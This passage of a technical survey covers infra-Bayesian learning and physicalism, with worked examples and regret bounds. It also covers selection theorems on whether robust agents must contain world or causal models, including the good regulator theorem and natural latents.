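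- Which universal computers are natural, in what sense can an agent be optimal in all environments, and which axioms single out AIXI? None of these is yet a statement. Hutter considered the first the hardest problem on his list.

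## Infra-Bayesian learning and physicalism

Reflective oracles solve the grain of truth problem by putting agents inside each other's hypothesis classes, but the agents have to share an uncomputable oracle. An agent on a real computer is much simpler than the world around it, so its hypothesis class will usually omit the true environment. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, lets an agent use hypotheses that describe part of the world and leave the rest open.

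### When the true environment is missing

A Bayesian's usual guarantees assume that one of its hypotheses is true. Suppose a Bayesian predicting coin flips gives prior weight 0.6 to the hypothesis that the coin lands heads with probability 1/4, and weight 0.4 to the hypothesis that it lands heads with probability 3/4. The flips actually alternate, starting with heads.

1. The Bayesian gives heads a probability of 0.45 and guesses tails. The coin lands heads.
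2. The weights are now 1/3 and 2/3, which gives heads a probability of about 0.58. The Bayesian guesses heads, and the coin lands tails.
3. The weights return to 0.6 and 0.4, and the cycle repeats.

The Bayesian is wrong every time, however much data it sees. Always guessing heads would be right half the time, so the Bayesian's regret against that rule is N/2 after N flips.

Adding hypotheses would fix this example, but Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, argue that adding them cannot work for an agent in the physical world, because the world is far more complex than the agent. In their example of a household robot, fixed probabilities describe fairly well how the robot moves and how the objects it handles behave. The people in the house are harder to predict and may change their behaviour in response to the robot. A hypothesis can still be true if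 it covers the objects and allows the people a range of behaviour.

### Credal sets and the maximin rule

A *credal set* is a closed convex set of probability distributions. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) motivates the idea with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. A second holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People usually value a $100 bet on the second urn below the same bet on the first, whichever colour they bet on. No single probability of red explains this. The chances of red and black sum to 1, so the two bets on the second urn should together be worth $100, as they are for the first.

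Suppose somebody believes only that the chance of drawing red from the second urn is between 0.4 and 0.6, and values each bet by its worst-case expected payoff. Either bet on the second urn is then worth $40, while a bet on the first is worth $50. An agent following this *maximin rule* chooses the action whose lowest expected reward, across the distributions in the credal set, is highest. If the set contains only one distribution, the rule reduces to maximising expected reward.

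Under the maximin rule, randomising can help. Tossing a fair coin to choose which colour to bet on wins with probability 1/2, whatever the mix, which raises the value of betting on the second urn from $40 to $50. A Bayesian never gains from randomising in this way.

### Infradistributions

Credal sets can make an agent abandon its own plans. Suppose somebody tosses a fair coin and a second coin of unknown bias, and hides both. The agent can take $40 or a bet that pays $100 if the fair coin shows heads. The bet is worth $50 in expectation, so the agent plans to take it. The agent then hears whether the coins match.

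If they match, the fair coin shows heads exactly when the second coin does, and the chance of that could be anything from 0 to 1. The bet's worst-case expected payoff is now $0, so the agent takes the $40. It would do the same if the coins differed. The agent therefore changes its mind whatever it hears, and could have predicted this from the start.

An *infradistribution* avoids the problem by recording what the agent's plan would have earned in the cases the agent has ruled out. In the finite setting, its elements are *a-measures*, pairs (λμ, b) where μ is a probability distribution, λ ≥ 0 is a scale factor and b ≥ 0 is a constant. An a-measure gives a reward function f the value λE_μ[f] + b. The infradistribution gives f the lowest of these values, scaled so that constant rewards of 0 and 1 have values 0 and 1, respectively. A credal set is the case where every λ is 1 and every b is 0.

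When the agent observes an event, it restricts each μ to that event and adds to b the expected reward from all other cases. In the example, let q be the second coin's chance of heads, and suppose the agent learns that the coins match. It adds 50(1 − q) dollars to b, the expected reward from the bet it planned to make if the coins differed. Betting now adds 50q, for a total of $50 whatever q is. Taking the $40 adds $20, because the coins match half the time. The total is then 20 + 50(1 − q), which is only $20 in the worst case, so the agent keeps to its plan and bets.

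### A bandit whose odds lie in an interval

In a *bandit* problem, an agent repeatedly chooses one of several actions, called arms, and receives a reward. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) uses a bandit with two arms. Arm 1 pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 pays 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities can change every round, and an adversary may choose them.

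Arm 1 guarantees an average of 0.3 and arm 2 guarantees 0.4, so the maximin rule always chooses arm 2. If arm 1 would have averaged 0.7 throughout, the agent could lose up to 0.3 per round by not choosing it. An agent that always chose arm 1 could lose up to 0.5 per round. A Bayesian must first choose a prior over the odds. A uniform prior also favours arm 2, while a prior concentrated on a case where arm 1 is better favours arm 1.

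*Infra-Bayesian regret* uses a lower benchmark than the better arm's reward. A hypothesis H assigns a credal set to each arm. Let V(H) be the highest average reward that any arm guarantees under H. In each round, after the agent picks an arm, an adversary that can use the whole history chooses a distribution from that arm's credal set. The regret over N rounds is N·V(H) minus the agent's expected total reward against the worst such adversary. In the example, V(H) is 0.4, so always choosing arm 2 has a regret of 0.

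The agent has nothing to learn here, because it knows the intervals. Suppose it also considers a second hypothesis, under which arm 1 pays with a probability between 0.6 and 0.7. The agent can start with arm 1 and switch permanently to arm 2 once its total reward after n rounds falls more than √(N ln N) below 0.6n.

- If the second hypothesis is true, arm 1 pays at least 0.6 on average, and a fall that large has a probability of at most 1/N. The expected regret is therefore below 1.
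- If only the first is true, the benchmark is 0.4 per round. Until the switch, the agent's total is at least 0.6n minus √(N ln N), so it can be at most √(N ln N) + 1 below the benchmark when it switches. From then on, arm 2 guarantees 0.4.

Appel and Kosoy call a class of hypotheses *learnable* if some algorithm keeps the regret below a constant times N^p, for some p < 1, under every hypothesis in the class. The algorithm may depend on N. This class of two hypotheses is learnable because √(N ln N) grows more slowly than N^0.51.

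### Infinitely many arms

With finitely many arms, standard algorithms for adversarial bandits achieve a regret of order √N. Kosoy therefore studies bandits with infinitely many arms. In her example, an algorithm sets the timing of a city's traffic lights. Residents make a fixed but unknown average number of leisure trips per day. They divide these trips unpredictably between the beach and the cinema, and may change their habits abruptly when a light's timing crosses some threshold. The algorithm can learn the average total number of trips and prepare for the worst division.

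The theorem covers hypotheses that constrain the average outcome by linear equations, such as "beach trips plus cinema trips average θ". The equations must depend linearly on d unknown parameters, and the reward must be a convex function of the outcome that does not change too steeply. Up to logarithmic factors and a term that does not grow with N, the regret is then at most

R · d² · w^(5/6) · √N / S.

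Here w is the number of independent equations, R measures the size of the hypotheses in a suitable norm, and S measures the angle at which the equations meet the boundary of the set of possible outcomes. The bound does not depend on the number of arms.

The algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the data so far. It picks the one that guarantees the highest reward and repeatedly pulls that hypothesis's best arm. If the average outcome stays close to what the hypothesis allows, the algorithm earns nearly the guaranteed reward and has little regret. Otherwise, it can discard at least 13% of the set's volume. After enough of these cuts, the set is so thin in one direction that it has effectively lost a dimension, which can happen at most d times.

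If there is a gap g > 0, the regret grows only as ln N, with a coefficient proportional to 1/g. A gap of g means that whenever a hypothesis predicts at least as much reward as the true one but its optimal arm is worse, the average outcomes that the two hypotheses allow for that arm differ by at least g.

The restriction to equations matters because, for one family of inequalities in D dimensions, Kosoy proves that regret grows at least as fast as N^((D−3)/(D−1)), which is N^0.9 for D = 21. An interval of odds is also defined by inequalities, so her upper bound does not directly cover bandits like the one above.

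### Which classes are learnable

Appel and Kosoy allow arbitrary credal sets and ask how much an agent can lose without learning anything. Suppose the agent currently predicts M̄(a) for each action a. A hypothesis M that predicts much more reward than the agent expects to earn could cause regret. If M and M̄ also predict different observations, the agent will soon learn which is wrong. The dangerous hypotheses are those that predict more reward but nearly the same observations.

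The *fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient* measures this danger. The agent picks a probability distribution p over actions, and an adversary then picks a weighting μ of hypotheses with a total weight of at most 1. For a given ε, the coefficient is

min over p, max over μ, of E[V(M) − f(a)], subject to E[D²(M̄(a) → M(a))] ≤ ε²,

for the worst possible M̄. Here f(a) is the reward that M̄ predicts for action a. D(M̄(a) → M(a)) is the distance from the prediction to the nearest distribution that M allows, so it is 0 if M allows the prediction itself. (The distance is the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how hard two distributions are to tell apart.)

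The class is learnable if the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of ε and the agent can make good enough predictions, but not if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every positive power. The upper and lower bounds on the growth of regret do not match. For a coefficient proportional to √ε, and ignoring prediction's contribution to regret, they are about N^(3/4) and N^(1/2) respectively.

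The predictions come from a betting market, an idea that Appel and Kosoy took partly from logical induction. Each hypothesis has a trader that profits if the hypothesis is true and the market's predictions are far from what the hypothesis allows. Another trader is needed to bet that the market is too optimistic, because a prediction can be consistent with a true hypothesis and still be wrong. If an arm guarantees at least 0.7 and pays 0.8, a prediction of 0.9 is consistent with the guarantee but too high. For a finite class of k hypotheses, the sum of the expected squared distances over all rounds is at most ln(2k/δ), with probability at least 1 − δ.

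The method reduces the dependence on the dimension from d² to d for the linear bandits above, which matches the classical theory. It also covers robust Markov decision processes, in which each state and action lead to a credal set over next states and rewards. For N episodes of h steps, with m states and k actions, the regret is of order √(h²m³kN), up to logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew as N^(2/3). The new result assumes that the total reward in each episode is suitably bounded. The algorithm is not computationally efficient.

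### Ambiguous online learning

*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies a simpler setting, without rewards or probabilities, where it is easier to see exactly how hard partial hypotheses are to learn. In each round, the learner sees an instance x, predicts a set of possible labels, and then sees the actual label. The true hypothesis h assigns to x a set h(x) of permitted labels. The prediction is correct if it contains the actual label and no label outside h(x).

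For example, the learner might have to work out the syntax of a programming language from a file. In Python, a line that starts with "2=" can only continue with another "=", while many symbols can follow "2==". The learner makes a mistake if it rules out the symbol that comes next in the file or allows one that the syntax forbids.

Kosoy proves that, for a finite set of labels, the number of mistakes over N rounds stays below a constant, grows as √N up to logarithmic factors, or equals N, depending on the class of hypotheses. The √N case does not occur in ordinary online learning, where each instance has a single correct label.

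A small hypothesis class shows where √N comes from. The labels are 0 and 1, and the instances are whole numbers. Under hypothesis k, both labels are possible for every instance except k, where only 1 is possible. If instance 5 keeps appearing with label 1, the learner cannot tell whether label 0 is also possible for it.

- The learner can predict {0, 1} for the first √N appearances of each instance. If it has seen only 1s by then, it predicts {1} until it sees a 0. If k is the true hypothesis, predicting {0, 1} is a mistake only at k, so this happens at most √N times. A 0 after the learner has switched to {1} is also a mistake, but it happens at most once per instance and only after √N appearances, so there are at most √N of these too.
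- An adversary can force about √N mistakes by showing one instance with label 1 for as long as the learner predicts {0, 1}. If this lasts √N rounds, the adversary declares that only 1 was ever possible there. If the learner switches to {1}, the adversary shows a 0 and moves to a new instance.

The same pattern appears in apple tasting, an older problem in which a learner sorts good apples from bad and must taste an apple to find out whether it was right. Kosoy proves that every apple-tasting problem translates into an ambiguous learning problem with exactly the same minimal number of mistakes.

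### Experiments with infra-Bayesian agents

Aryal and colleagues built an infra-Bayesian agent for small problems with finitely many outcomes. With a single a-measure, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent in four ordinary bandit problems, as the theory predicts.

Their main test adds a trap. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. In a risky world, each pull of the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The reported regrets are for runs of 100 rounds with a 1% chance of this loss per pull. The Bayesian agents assign a prior probability to the world being risky. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns no such probability and prepares for the worst case, but it uses an ordinary prior over which arm is the 0.7 arm.

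| True share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent learns which arm gives more reward and then avoids it, because any trap would be on that arm. In a risky world, the agent does as well as a Bayesian with the right prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. In a safe world, it gives up 0.4 reward per round, and its median regret is about a hundred times the Bayesian's.

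These results are evidence about wrong priors more than about missing hypotheses, since even the badly calibrated Bayesian assigned 1% probability to the true kind of world. It did badly because it loses far more in a single catastrophe than it can regain in 100 rounds.

The agent also played a version of Newcomb's problem in which a transparent box holds $1, and an opaque box holds $10 if a predictor expects the agent to leave the $1 behind. The agent took only the opaque box when the predictor was more than 55% accurate, which is the policy that earns the most. Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so this tested its decision rule, not its learning.

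### Caution, and the distance from trained networks

The safe worlds illustrate the usual objection to maximin, that it sacrifices too much to guard against unlikely dangers. Part of the reply is that several hypotheses can be true at once. Appel and Kosoy point out that an agent with low regret under all of them earns about as much as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees. In the interval bandit, if arm 1 yields at least 0.6, the learner described above earns about 0.6 per round, even though the more cautious hypothesis is also true.

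That reply assumes that the agent can experiment safely. To do better in the safe worlds, Aryal and colleagues' agent would have to try the arm that may be trapped. It never does so on purpose because its designers put safe and risky worlds into one set and had it plan for the worst case. If they had made "safe" and "risky" separate hypotheses, an algorithm like Kosoy's would have started with the more optimistic one and pulled that arm. Whether the theory produces a cautious or a bold agent therefore depends on the designer's choice of hypotheses.

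A related objection is that a credal set can be as arbitrary as a prior. If the interval for arm 1 is too narrow, the guarantee may be false, and if the interval runs from 0 to 1, the guarantee is useless. Still, an interval can correctly describe a process that has no fixed odds, and a learner can compare several intervals with the data.

The theory is also far from describing trained neural networks. Aryal and colleagues' agent handles only problems with no changing state and a small set of hypotheses, and Appel and Kosoy's algorithms are too slow to run at scale. Kosoy expects that deep learning satisfies strong generalisation guarantees that nobody yet knows how to state, and that the theory will help to find them. So far, no theorem connects infra-Bayesian regret to what a network learns in training.

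### Agents as part of the physical world

Like AIXI, the agents discussed so far stand outside the world they describe, and their hypotheses predict what the agent will observe. To derive these predictions from the laws of physics, a hypothesis needs a *bridge rule* that specifies where the agent is and how physical states determine its observations. Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, argue that needing a bridge rule causes several problems.

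- The bridge rule probably takes more bits to describe than the laws of physics, so a preference for simple hypotheses no longer favours simple physics.
- "Every pixel of my camera is black" is a simple event for the agent, so a hypothesis in which the world then changes completely is also fairly simple. But throwing a towel over the camera should not make anyone doubt physics.
- The agent takes its own existence for granted, so it cannot count it in favour of a theory such as evolution that the theory explains how the agent came to exist.

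A *physicalist hypothesis*, which has no bridge rule, consists of a finite set of possible physical states and a credal set Θ over pairs (y, x), where y lists the output of every program and x is the physical state. The agent can therefore be uncertain about mathematics and physics together. Θ also includes scaled-down distributions, whose probabilities sum to less than 1.

The *bridge transform* then determines which programs the universe runs. It adds to each pair a set α of lists of outputs, which always includes the true list y. The smaller α is, the more the physical world reveals about the outputs. The transform allows a distribution over triples (α, y, x) if the distribution passes a test for every rule that replaces one list of outputs with another. The test applies the rule to y, discards the cases where the new list is outside α, and checks that Θ still allows what remains. It reflects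 the idea that if the physical world does not reveal an output, the same physical state must have been possible with a different output.

A tiny example has a single program that outputs 0 or 1, with nothing known about the odds, and a universe of one memory cell.

- Suppose the cell always holds a copy of the output. If the output is 1, the cell holds 1. Could α be {0, 1}? Changing the output to 0 leaves a cell that holds 1, which Θ forbids. So α must be {1}, and the universe runs the program.
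- Suppose the cell always holds 0. Changing the output now gives a pair that Θ allows, so α can be {0, 1}. The universe need not run the program.
- Suppose the cell always holds 0, but the agent is certain that the output is 1. Changing the output to 0 gives a pair that Θ forbids, so α must be {1}. The transform now treats the program as running, although the cell has nothing to do with it.

The last case shows why the theory needs credal sets. Kosoy explains in the discussion of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* that, with an ordinary probability distribution, the transform implies that more or less all programs are always running. Whether the universe runs a program is a meaningful question only for an agent that is uncertain about the program's output and assigns no probabilities to the possible outputs.

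The agent's own source code is one of these programs. It takes a history of observations as input and outputs an action. Instead of a bridge rule, Kosoy and Appel use the transform to find the inputs on which the universe runs this code. If the universe runs the code on a certain history, it contains a copy of the agent that has observed that history.

### The monotonicity principle

When the cell always holds 0, the transform allows α to be {0, 1}, but it also allows α to contain only the true output. In the second case, any change of output falls outside α, so there is nothing to check. The transform can therefore rule out that a program is not running, but never that it is running.

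If an agent that prepares for the worst case disliked a certain program, it would have to assume that every universe runs that program, even a universe that consists of a constant memory cell. The *monotonicity principle* excludes such preferences by requiring that the agent never consider an outcome worse because the universe runs more programs.

Kosoy illustrates this with an agent that cares only about two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. Having both experiences must be at least as good as having either one alone, and either one must be at least as good as having neither. The agent can prefer red to green, but it cannot consider the green room worse than no experience.

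The theory implies that total destruction of the universe is always the worst possible outcome, and that creating another, causally separate world can never be bad, whatever happens there. For a selfish agent, death is the worst outcome and extra copies of itself never do harm. A reader objected that people can easily imagine outcomes worse than death, and asked how the theory could then describe human preferences. Kosoy replied that she didn't know, and listed some possibilities. In a later review she called this the strongest objection to the theory, and wrote that every solution she knew required "biting a strange philosophical bullet".

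In the memory cell example, one could drop the principle by counting a program as running only if the transform rules out the possibility that it isn't running. This works because the alternatives are easy to compare. In general, though, the transform allows a set of probability distributions over different values of α, and one would have to define which of them represent the fewest running programs.

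The problem also affects alignment research because PreDCA, an alignment method proposed by Kosoy, depends on infra-Bayesian physicalism. A method that cannot represent ordinary human preferences about suffering could serve people badly.

### Open questions

- In the middle case of ambiguous online learning, is the minimal number of mistakes always at most a constant times √N, where the constant may depend on the class? Kosoy's upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of about √(log N). This is ready as stated.
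- For k hypotheses and l labels, Kosoy's bound on the number of mistakes is of order l√(N log k). Can √l replace l? She shows that no smaller power of l is possible. This is ready as stated.
- If a class's fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient is at least a constant times √ε for all small ε, must the regret of every algorithm grow at least as fast as N^(3/4 − δ), for every δ > 0? This is ready as stated.
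- Can the regret bound for linear imprecise bandits do without w, the number of equations? Kosoy does not know whether w is necessary. An exact version asks for a bound of √N times a polynomial in the other parameters and log N. This is ready as stated.
- Is there a polynomial-time algorithm for robust Markov decision processes whose regret is √N times a polynomial in the numbers of steps, states and actions, up to logarithmic factors? Appel and Kosoy leave this open. It is ready after a choice of how to encode rewards and, for a negative answer, of a hardness assumption.
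- Which infinite classes are learnable? Appel and Kosoy's positive result requires good predictions, but an agent may not need them. If every action gives the same reward, for example, it has no regret however badly it predicts. This is not yet a statement, because nobody has defined the condition that should replace good predictions.
- How many mistakes does ambiguous online learning take when no hypothesis in the class is true? This is not yet a statement, because the definition of a mistake refers to the true hypothesis.
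- Can physicalist hypotheses do without physical states? Kosoy suggests that it "might be about the same" to use a simplicity prior over outputs and the sets α alone, restricted to hypotheses that the bridge transform leaves unchanged. This is ready after a choice of description language and of when two priors count as the same.
- Can a modified bridge transform allow preferences that violate the monotonicity principle? This is not yet a statement, because it needs a definition of which programs count as running.
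- What regret bound can a physicalist agent satisfy? This is not yet a statement. Kosoy and Appel have not proved regret bounds for such agents, and a bound would first need an agreed definition of learning for an agent that is part of the world.
- Is infra-Bayesian physicalism a good description of what Kosoy calls "the type of mind to which all sufficiently advanced minds eventually converge"? She conjectures that there is such a type. This is not yet a statement, because "advanced" and "converge" have no definitions here.

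## Whether robust behaviour implies a world model

The agents in the preceding sections have beliefs and goals by definition. A *selection theorem* instead assumes that a system performs well in some range of situations, and concludes that the system must have some internal feature, such as a model of its environment.

### The agent structure problem

The most ambitious selection theorem would show that a system with agent-like behaviour probably has agent-like structure, which *Agent structure problem* calls a "pre-formal conjecture". In John Wentworth's version of the conjecture, quoted in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, a system that steers distant parts of the world into a small portion of their possible states very probably has an internal world model and a search process. According to *Behavior versus structure*, this matters for safety because agent-like behaviour on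 some inputs need not carry over to others, whereas agent-like structure does.

Without further conditions, the conjecture that robust behaviour implies a world model is false, because a lookup table with an entry for every possible history can reproduce the behaviour of any planner, yet it contains only a list of actions. Suppose a robot makes one yes-or-no observation per step and acts for 50 steps. The table needs about 2 quadrillion entries, and each extra step doubles that number, while a planner's code stays about the same length, so a limit on size can exclude the table and still allow the planner.

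A size limit is not enough, because a short program might succeed by some method other than a table or a search. "Very probably" is also undefined without a probability distribution over systems, such as one that favours short programs. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* calls for formal counting arguments. One such argument might show that nearly all programs of a given length that perform well also plan. That requires a test for whether a program contains a world model, and nobody has supplied one.

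It is also unclear what would refute the conjecture. A reader of *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* asked whether a single system that steers the world without a model or planning would be enough. The reply was that such a system could refute it, but might only show that the problem description was missing a condition.

### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem titled *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. Their regulator observes a system's state and chooses a response, and the state and response together determine an outcome. A good regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible. Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that the theorem establishes only that some optimal regulator is a deterministic function of the state. That function is the "model", and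 it can be trivial. For example, if the outcome depends only on the response, a regulator that always gives the same response is optimal.

Wentworth repaired the theorem in 2021 by changing the task. The regulator now observes some data, stores a summary, and only then learns which of many games it has to play. Suppose the data concern tomorrow's weather and each game offers, at some price, a bet that pays $1 if it rains. If the price is 65 cents, the regulator should take the bet when the chance of rain is 70% but not when it is 60%. If any price is possible, the summary has to determine the chance of rain. With a rich enough set of games, the summary has to contain everything the data imply about the system's state. The result assumes that the regulator plays optimally, and it constrains what the summary contains but not how the regulator uses it.

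### Causal models from robust agents

The price at which somebody stops betting also reveals their probability to an observer. Richens and Everitt extend this idea to whole causal models.

Levine motivates their theorem with a thermostat. If somebody connects it to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it makes a cold room colder. An agent that kept succeeding after such changes would have to account for what causes what.

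A *causal Bayesian network* is a graph with arrows from causes to effects, and a table for each variable that gives its probabilities for every setting of its direct causes. A *causal influence diagram* adds a utility and a decision, which the agent makes based on what it observes. A *local intervention* applies a fixed function to one variable, such as setting it to a constant or flipping it. The function cannot depend on other variables, so an experimenter can specify it without knowing which way the arrows point. The experimenter can also hide observations from the agent, or use a mixture of interventions, choosing among them at random with stated probabilities. The agent learns which mixture is in use and responds with a policy.

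The theorem makes three main assumptions:

- The observer knows the utility function.
- The decision does not affect the environmental variables on which the utility depends.
- No single policy is best for every distribution of those variables.

For almost all such diagrams, the optimal policies for all mixtures of local interventions determine the graph and the tables for every variable that influences the utility. If the agent's regret is at most δ under every mixture, an observer can recover the tables up to an error that grows linearly with δ when δ is small, but may miss weak causal links. Conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to calculate policies with low regret.

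"Almost all" excludes finely tuned cases. For example, a variable that changes the spread of a payoff but not its average never changes the best decision, so behaviour cannot reveal it.

### A worked example with two treatments

A doctor chooses between treatment A, which cures strain 0 of an infection, and treatment B, which cures strain 1. A cure is worth 1 and a failure 0. 70% of patients are unvaccinated, and strain 0 is present in 80% of unvaccinated patients and 30% of vaccinated ones. The doctor knows these figures but sees no test results. The observer sees only the doctor's choices, not the figures.

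1. The experimenter makes every patient unvaccinated. Let p be the probability of strain 0. The doctor chooses A, which reveals only that p is at least 1/2.
2. The experimenter now leaves the strain alone with probability q and otherwise sets it to strain 1. Treatment A is worth qp, and B is worth 1 − qp.
3. As q falls from 1, the doctor switches to B when qp = 1/2, which happens at q = 0.625. The observer calculates p = 1/(2 × 0.625) = 0.8.
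4. With every patient vaccinated, the doctor starts with B, so the experimenter mixes in strain 0 instead. The switch comes when q(1 − p) = 1/2, at q ≈ 0.714, so p is 0.3. Since vaccination changes the odds, there is an arrow from vaccination to strain.
5. With vaccination left alone, the switch comes at q ≈ 0.769, so 65% of all patients have strain 0. If v is the unvaccinated share, then 0.8v + 0.3(1 − v) = 0.65, and v is 0.7.

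The observer now has the whole causal model. If the doctor's regret can be as high as 0.05, the switch in step 3 can come anywhere between q = 0.594 and q = 0.656, and the estimate of p lies between 0.76 and 0.84.

### Decisions that change the world

The second assumption excludes most of robotics and control. Richens and Everitt expect that the theorem holds without it, but a direct extension fails in the smallest case. Suppose an agent wants a lamp to light, and it lights with probability a if the agent puts a switch up and b if the agent puts it down. Interventions can force the lamp on or off, or invert it. Under any mixture of interventions, the best switch position depends only on which of a and b is larger, and on whether the mixture inverts the lamp more often than it leaves it alone. An optimal agent therefore behaves identically when a and b are 0.9 and 0.2 and when they are 0.6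 and 0.5.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, get round this by giving the agent goals that take many steps. The environment is a Markov decision process without rewards. It is finite, its rules do not change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the state and does not randomise. A goal of depth n is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as "eventually reach this state" or "take this action now", or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal of depth n, the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best policy. Its policy then determines each transition probability P with an error of at most

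√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.3 and n = 101, the error is at most 0.065 for an optimal agent and 0.21 for one that succeeds only a tenth as often.

An observer can estimate the probability P that an action leads to a particular state by offering the agent two ways to succeed. The agent can press a red button, then try the action 50 times and reach the state at most k times, or it can press a green button, then try 50 times and reach the state more than k times. The button it presses reveals which result it treats as more likely. As k rises, an optimal agent switches from green to red near the median number of times the action reaches the state, which is 15 if P is 0.3.

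Optimal behaviour on goals about only the next step does not imply a world model. Every policy that is optimal for such goals would also be optimal in a world where all actions have the same effects, whatever the probabilities of those effects.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise. An agent that tosses a coin to choose its button succeeds at least half as often as the best policy, but its choices reveal nothing about the environment, so δ has to be below 1/2. The paper also gives simpler goals that work for deterministic agents, again with δ below 1/2. The agent chooses between r successes in a row and s failures in a row. If the probability P of success is 0.3, an optimal agent prefers two successes (9%) to ten failures (2.8%), but ten failures to three successes (2.7%). These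 two choices show that P is between about 0.245 and 0.302. With such goals the error shrinks like log n / n, faster than 1/√n.

### Whether the agent has to contain the model

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists predictive models, video generators and learned simulators among the things people call world models. In the 2025 theorem, a world model is any approximation of the transition probabilities, and the theorem shows that the policy determines one.

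A lookup table with a good action for every goal and history also satisfies the theorem's conditions. An observer could extract the probabilities from it with the same questions, even though no part of the table predicts anything. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it. The theorems therefore leave the agent structure problem open.

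If a robust policy determines a causal model, a training method can guarantee such a policy only if its data and built-in assumptions also determine that model. Correlations between symptoms and diseases, for instance, do not generally establish which causes which. To find out whether a network uses a model, researchers have to look inside it. Kenneth Li and colleagues did this in 2022 with a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. They found a representation of the board, and when they altered it, the network's predictions changed to match.

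Another objection is that the button goals test knowledge of probabilities almost directly, so it is unsurprising that an agent needs the probabilities to do well. Most ordinary tasks, such as delivering a parcel, do not have this form. Cifuentes's result for partially observed worlds strengthens the objection, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals refer to hidden states and have no time limit, so after the first press the agent can move at random until it happens to finish, without needing to notice that it has. If the goals referred to observations instead, an optimal agent would not need to know the hidden world.

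Richens and colleagues found some experimental evidence that the extraction does not depend on the theorem's strict assumptions. They trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The extracted probabilities were still accurate on average, and the error shrank roughly as 1/√n, where n is the depth of goals the agents could handle.

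### Recovering goals and beliefs together

Both theorems assume that the observer knows the agent's goal. The robot that goes left in the hallway with locked doors may want to gain points and believe that the left room adds them, or want to lose points and believe that it subtracts them. Levine notes that behaviour cannot identify both the goal and the model without further assumptions, a result due to Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann.

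In the medical example, the switch at q = 0.625 means that p is 0.8 if the two cures are worth the same, or about 0.87 if curing strain 1 is worth 1.2 times as much as curing strain 0. The experimenter can separate these cases by setting the strain directly, with known odds. The doctor would then switch when the chance of strain 0 is 50% in the first case and about 55% in the second. But this assumes that the doctor believes the stated odds and tries to get the best result. A doctor who wanted patients to stay ill, but always chose the worst option for that purpose, would behave identically.

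Richens and colleagues also consider an agent that pursues its goals well only according to its own model. The same algorithm then recovers that model, including its mistakes. In Levine's example of a dangerous false belief, a delivery drone's map marks a motorway as the destination, and the algorithm would recover that faulty map.

### How many experiments it takes

The theorem about causal models assumes that the observer knows the agent's exact policy under every intervention. In a real experiment, the observer sees one action at a time, and an agent with some regret may randomise. Levine's problem MAIS-02 is to find how many such experiments it takes to determine the graph and the tables to within η, and how that number depends on δ, when all variables are binary and the utility is known.

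Finding a single switch point looks easy. If one action is better than the other by at least 4δ, the agent chooses the worse one at most a quarter of the time, so the observer can soon identify the better one by majority vote over repeated trials. The observer can then keep halving the interval that contains the switch point until the difference between the actions is close to δ.

Variables further from the utility are harder to estimate. In step 5 of the example, the observer divides by 0.5, the difference that vaccination makes to the strain, so any error doubles. If the difference were 0.01, the error would grow a hundredfold. "Almost all diagrams" includes diagrams with arbitrarily small differences, so a theorem about finite samples has to assume a minimum difference.

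### Natural latents

An observer who extracts a model has to express it in some set of variables. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) asks when one agent's concepts must translate into another's. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observables, X₁ and X₂, but explain them by different hidden variables, or *latents*. For each agent, X₁ and X₂ are independent given the latent, a condition called *mediation*. Alice's latent is *natural* if it also satisfies *redundancy*, which means that X₁ alone and X₂ alone each determine it.

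For example, suppose a machine prints the same random suit on two cards and adds an independent random number to each. The suit is a natural latent because it can be read from either card and, once it is known, one card's number gives no information about the other card.

If Alice's latent is natural, Bob's latent determines it. X₁ and X₂ are independent given the value of Bob's latent. Alice's latent is a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂, so given that value it is independent of itself and must be constant. Conversely, Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, so a guarantee that covers every choice he could make requires Alice's latent to be a function of each, and therefore natural. Both directions still hold when there are small errors in the conditions.

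Natural latents do not always exist, and the theorem covers only observables about which the agents make the same predictions. An AI system that predicts much better than people do would share their predictions about fewer observables.

A looser definition allows a latent to contain random noise. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever such a latent approximately exists, so does a noise-free one with comparable errors. Their August 2025 proof contained a step they could not repair, and a new proof followed a year later. While the question was open, Harwood noted in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* that any function of two observables satisfies redundancy up to the entropy of each observable given the other.

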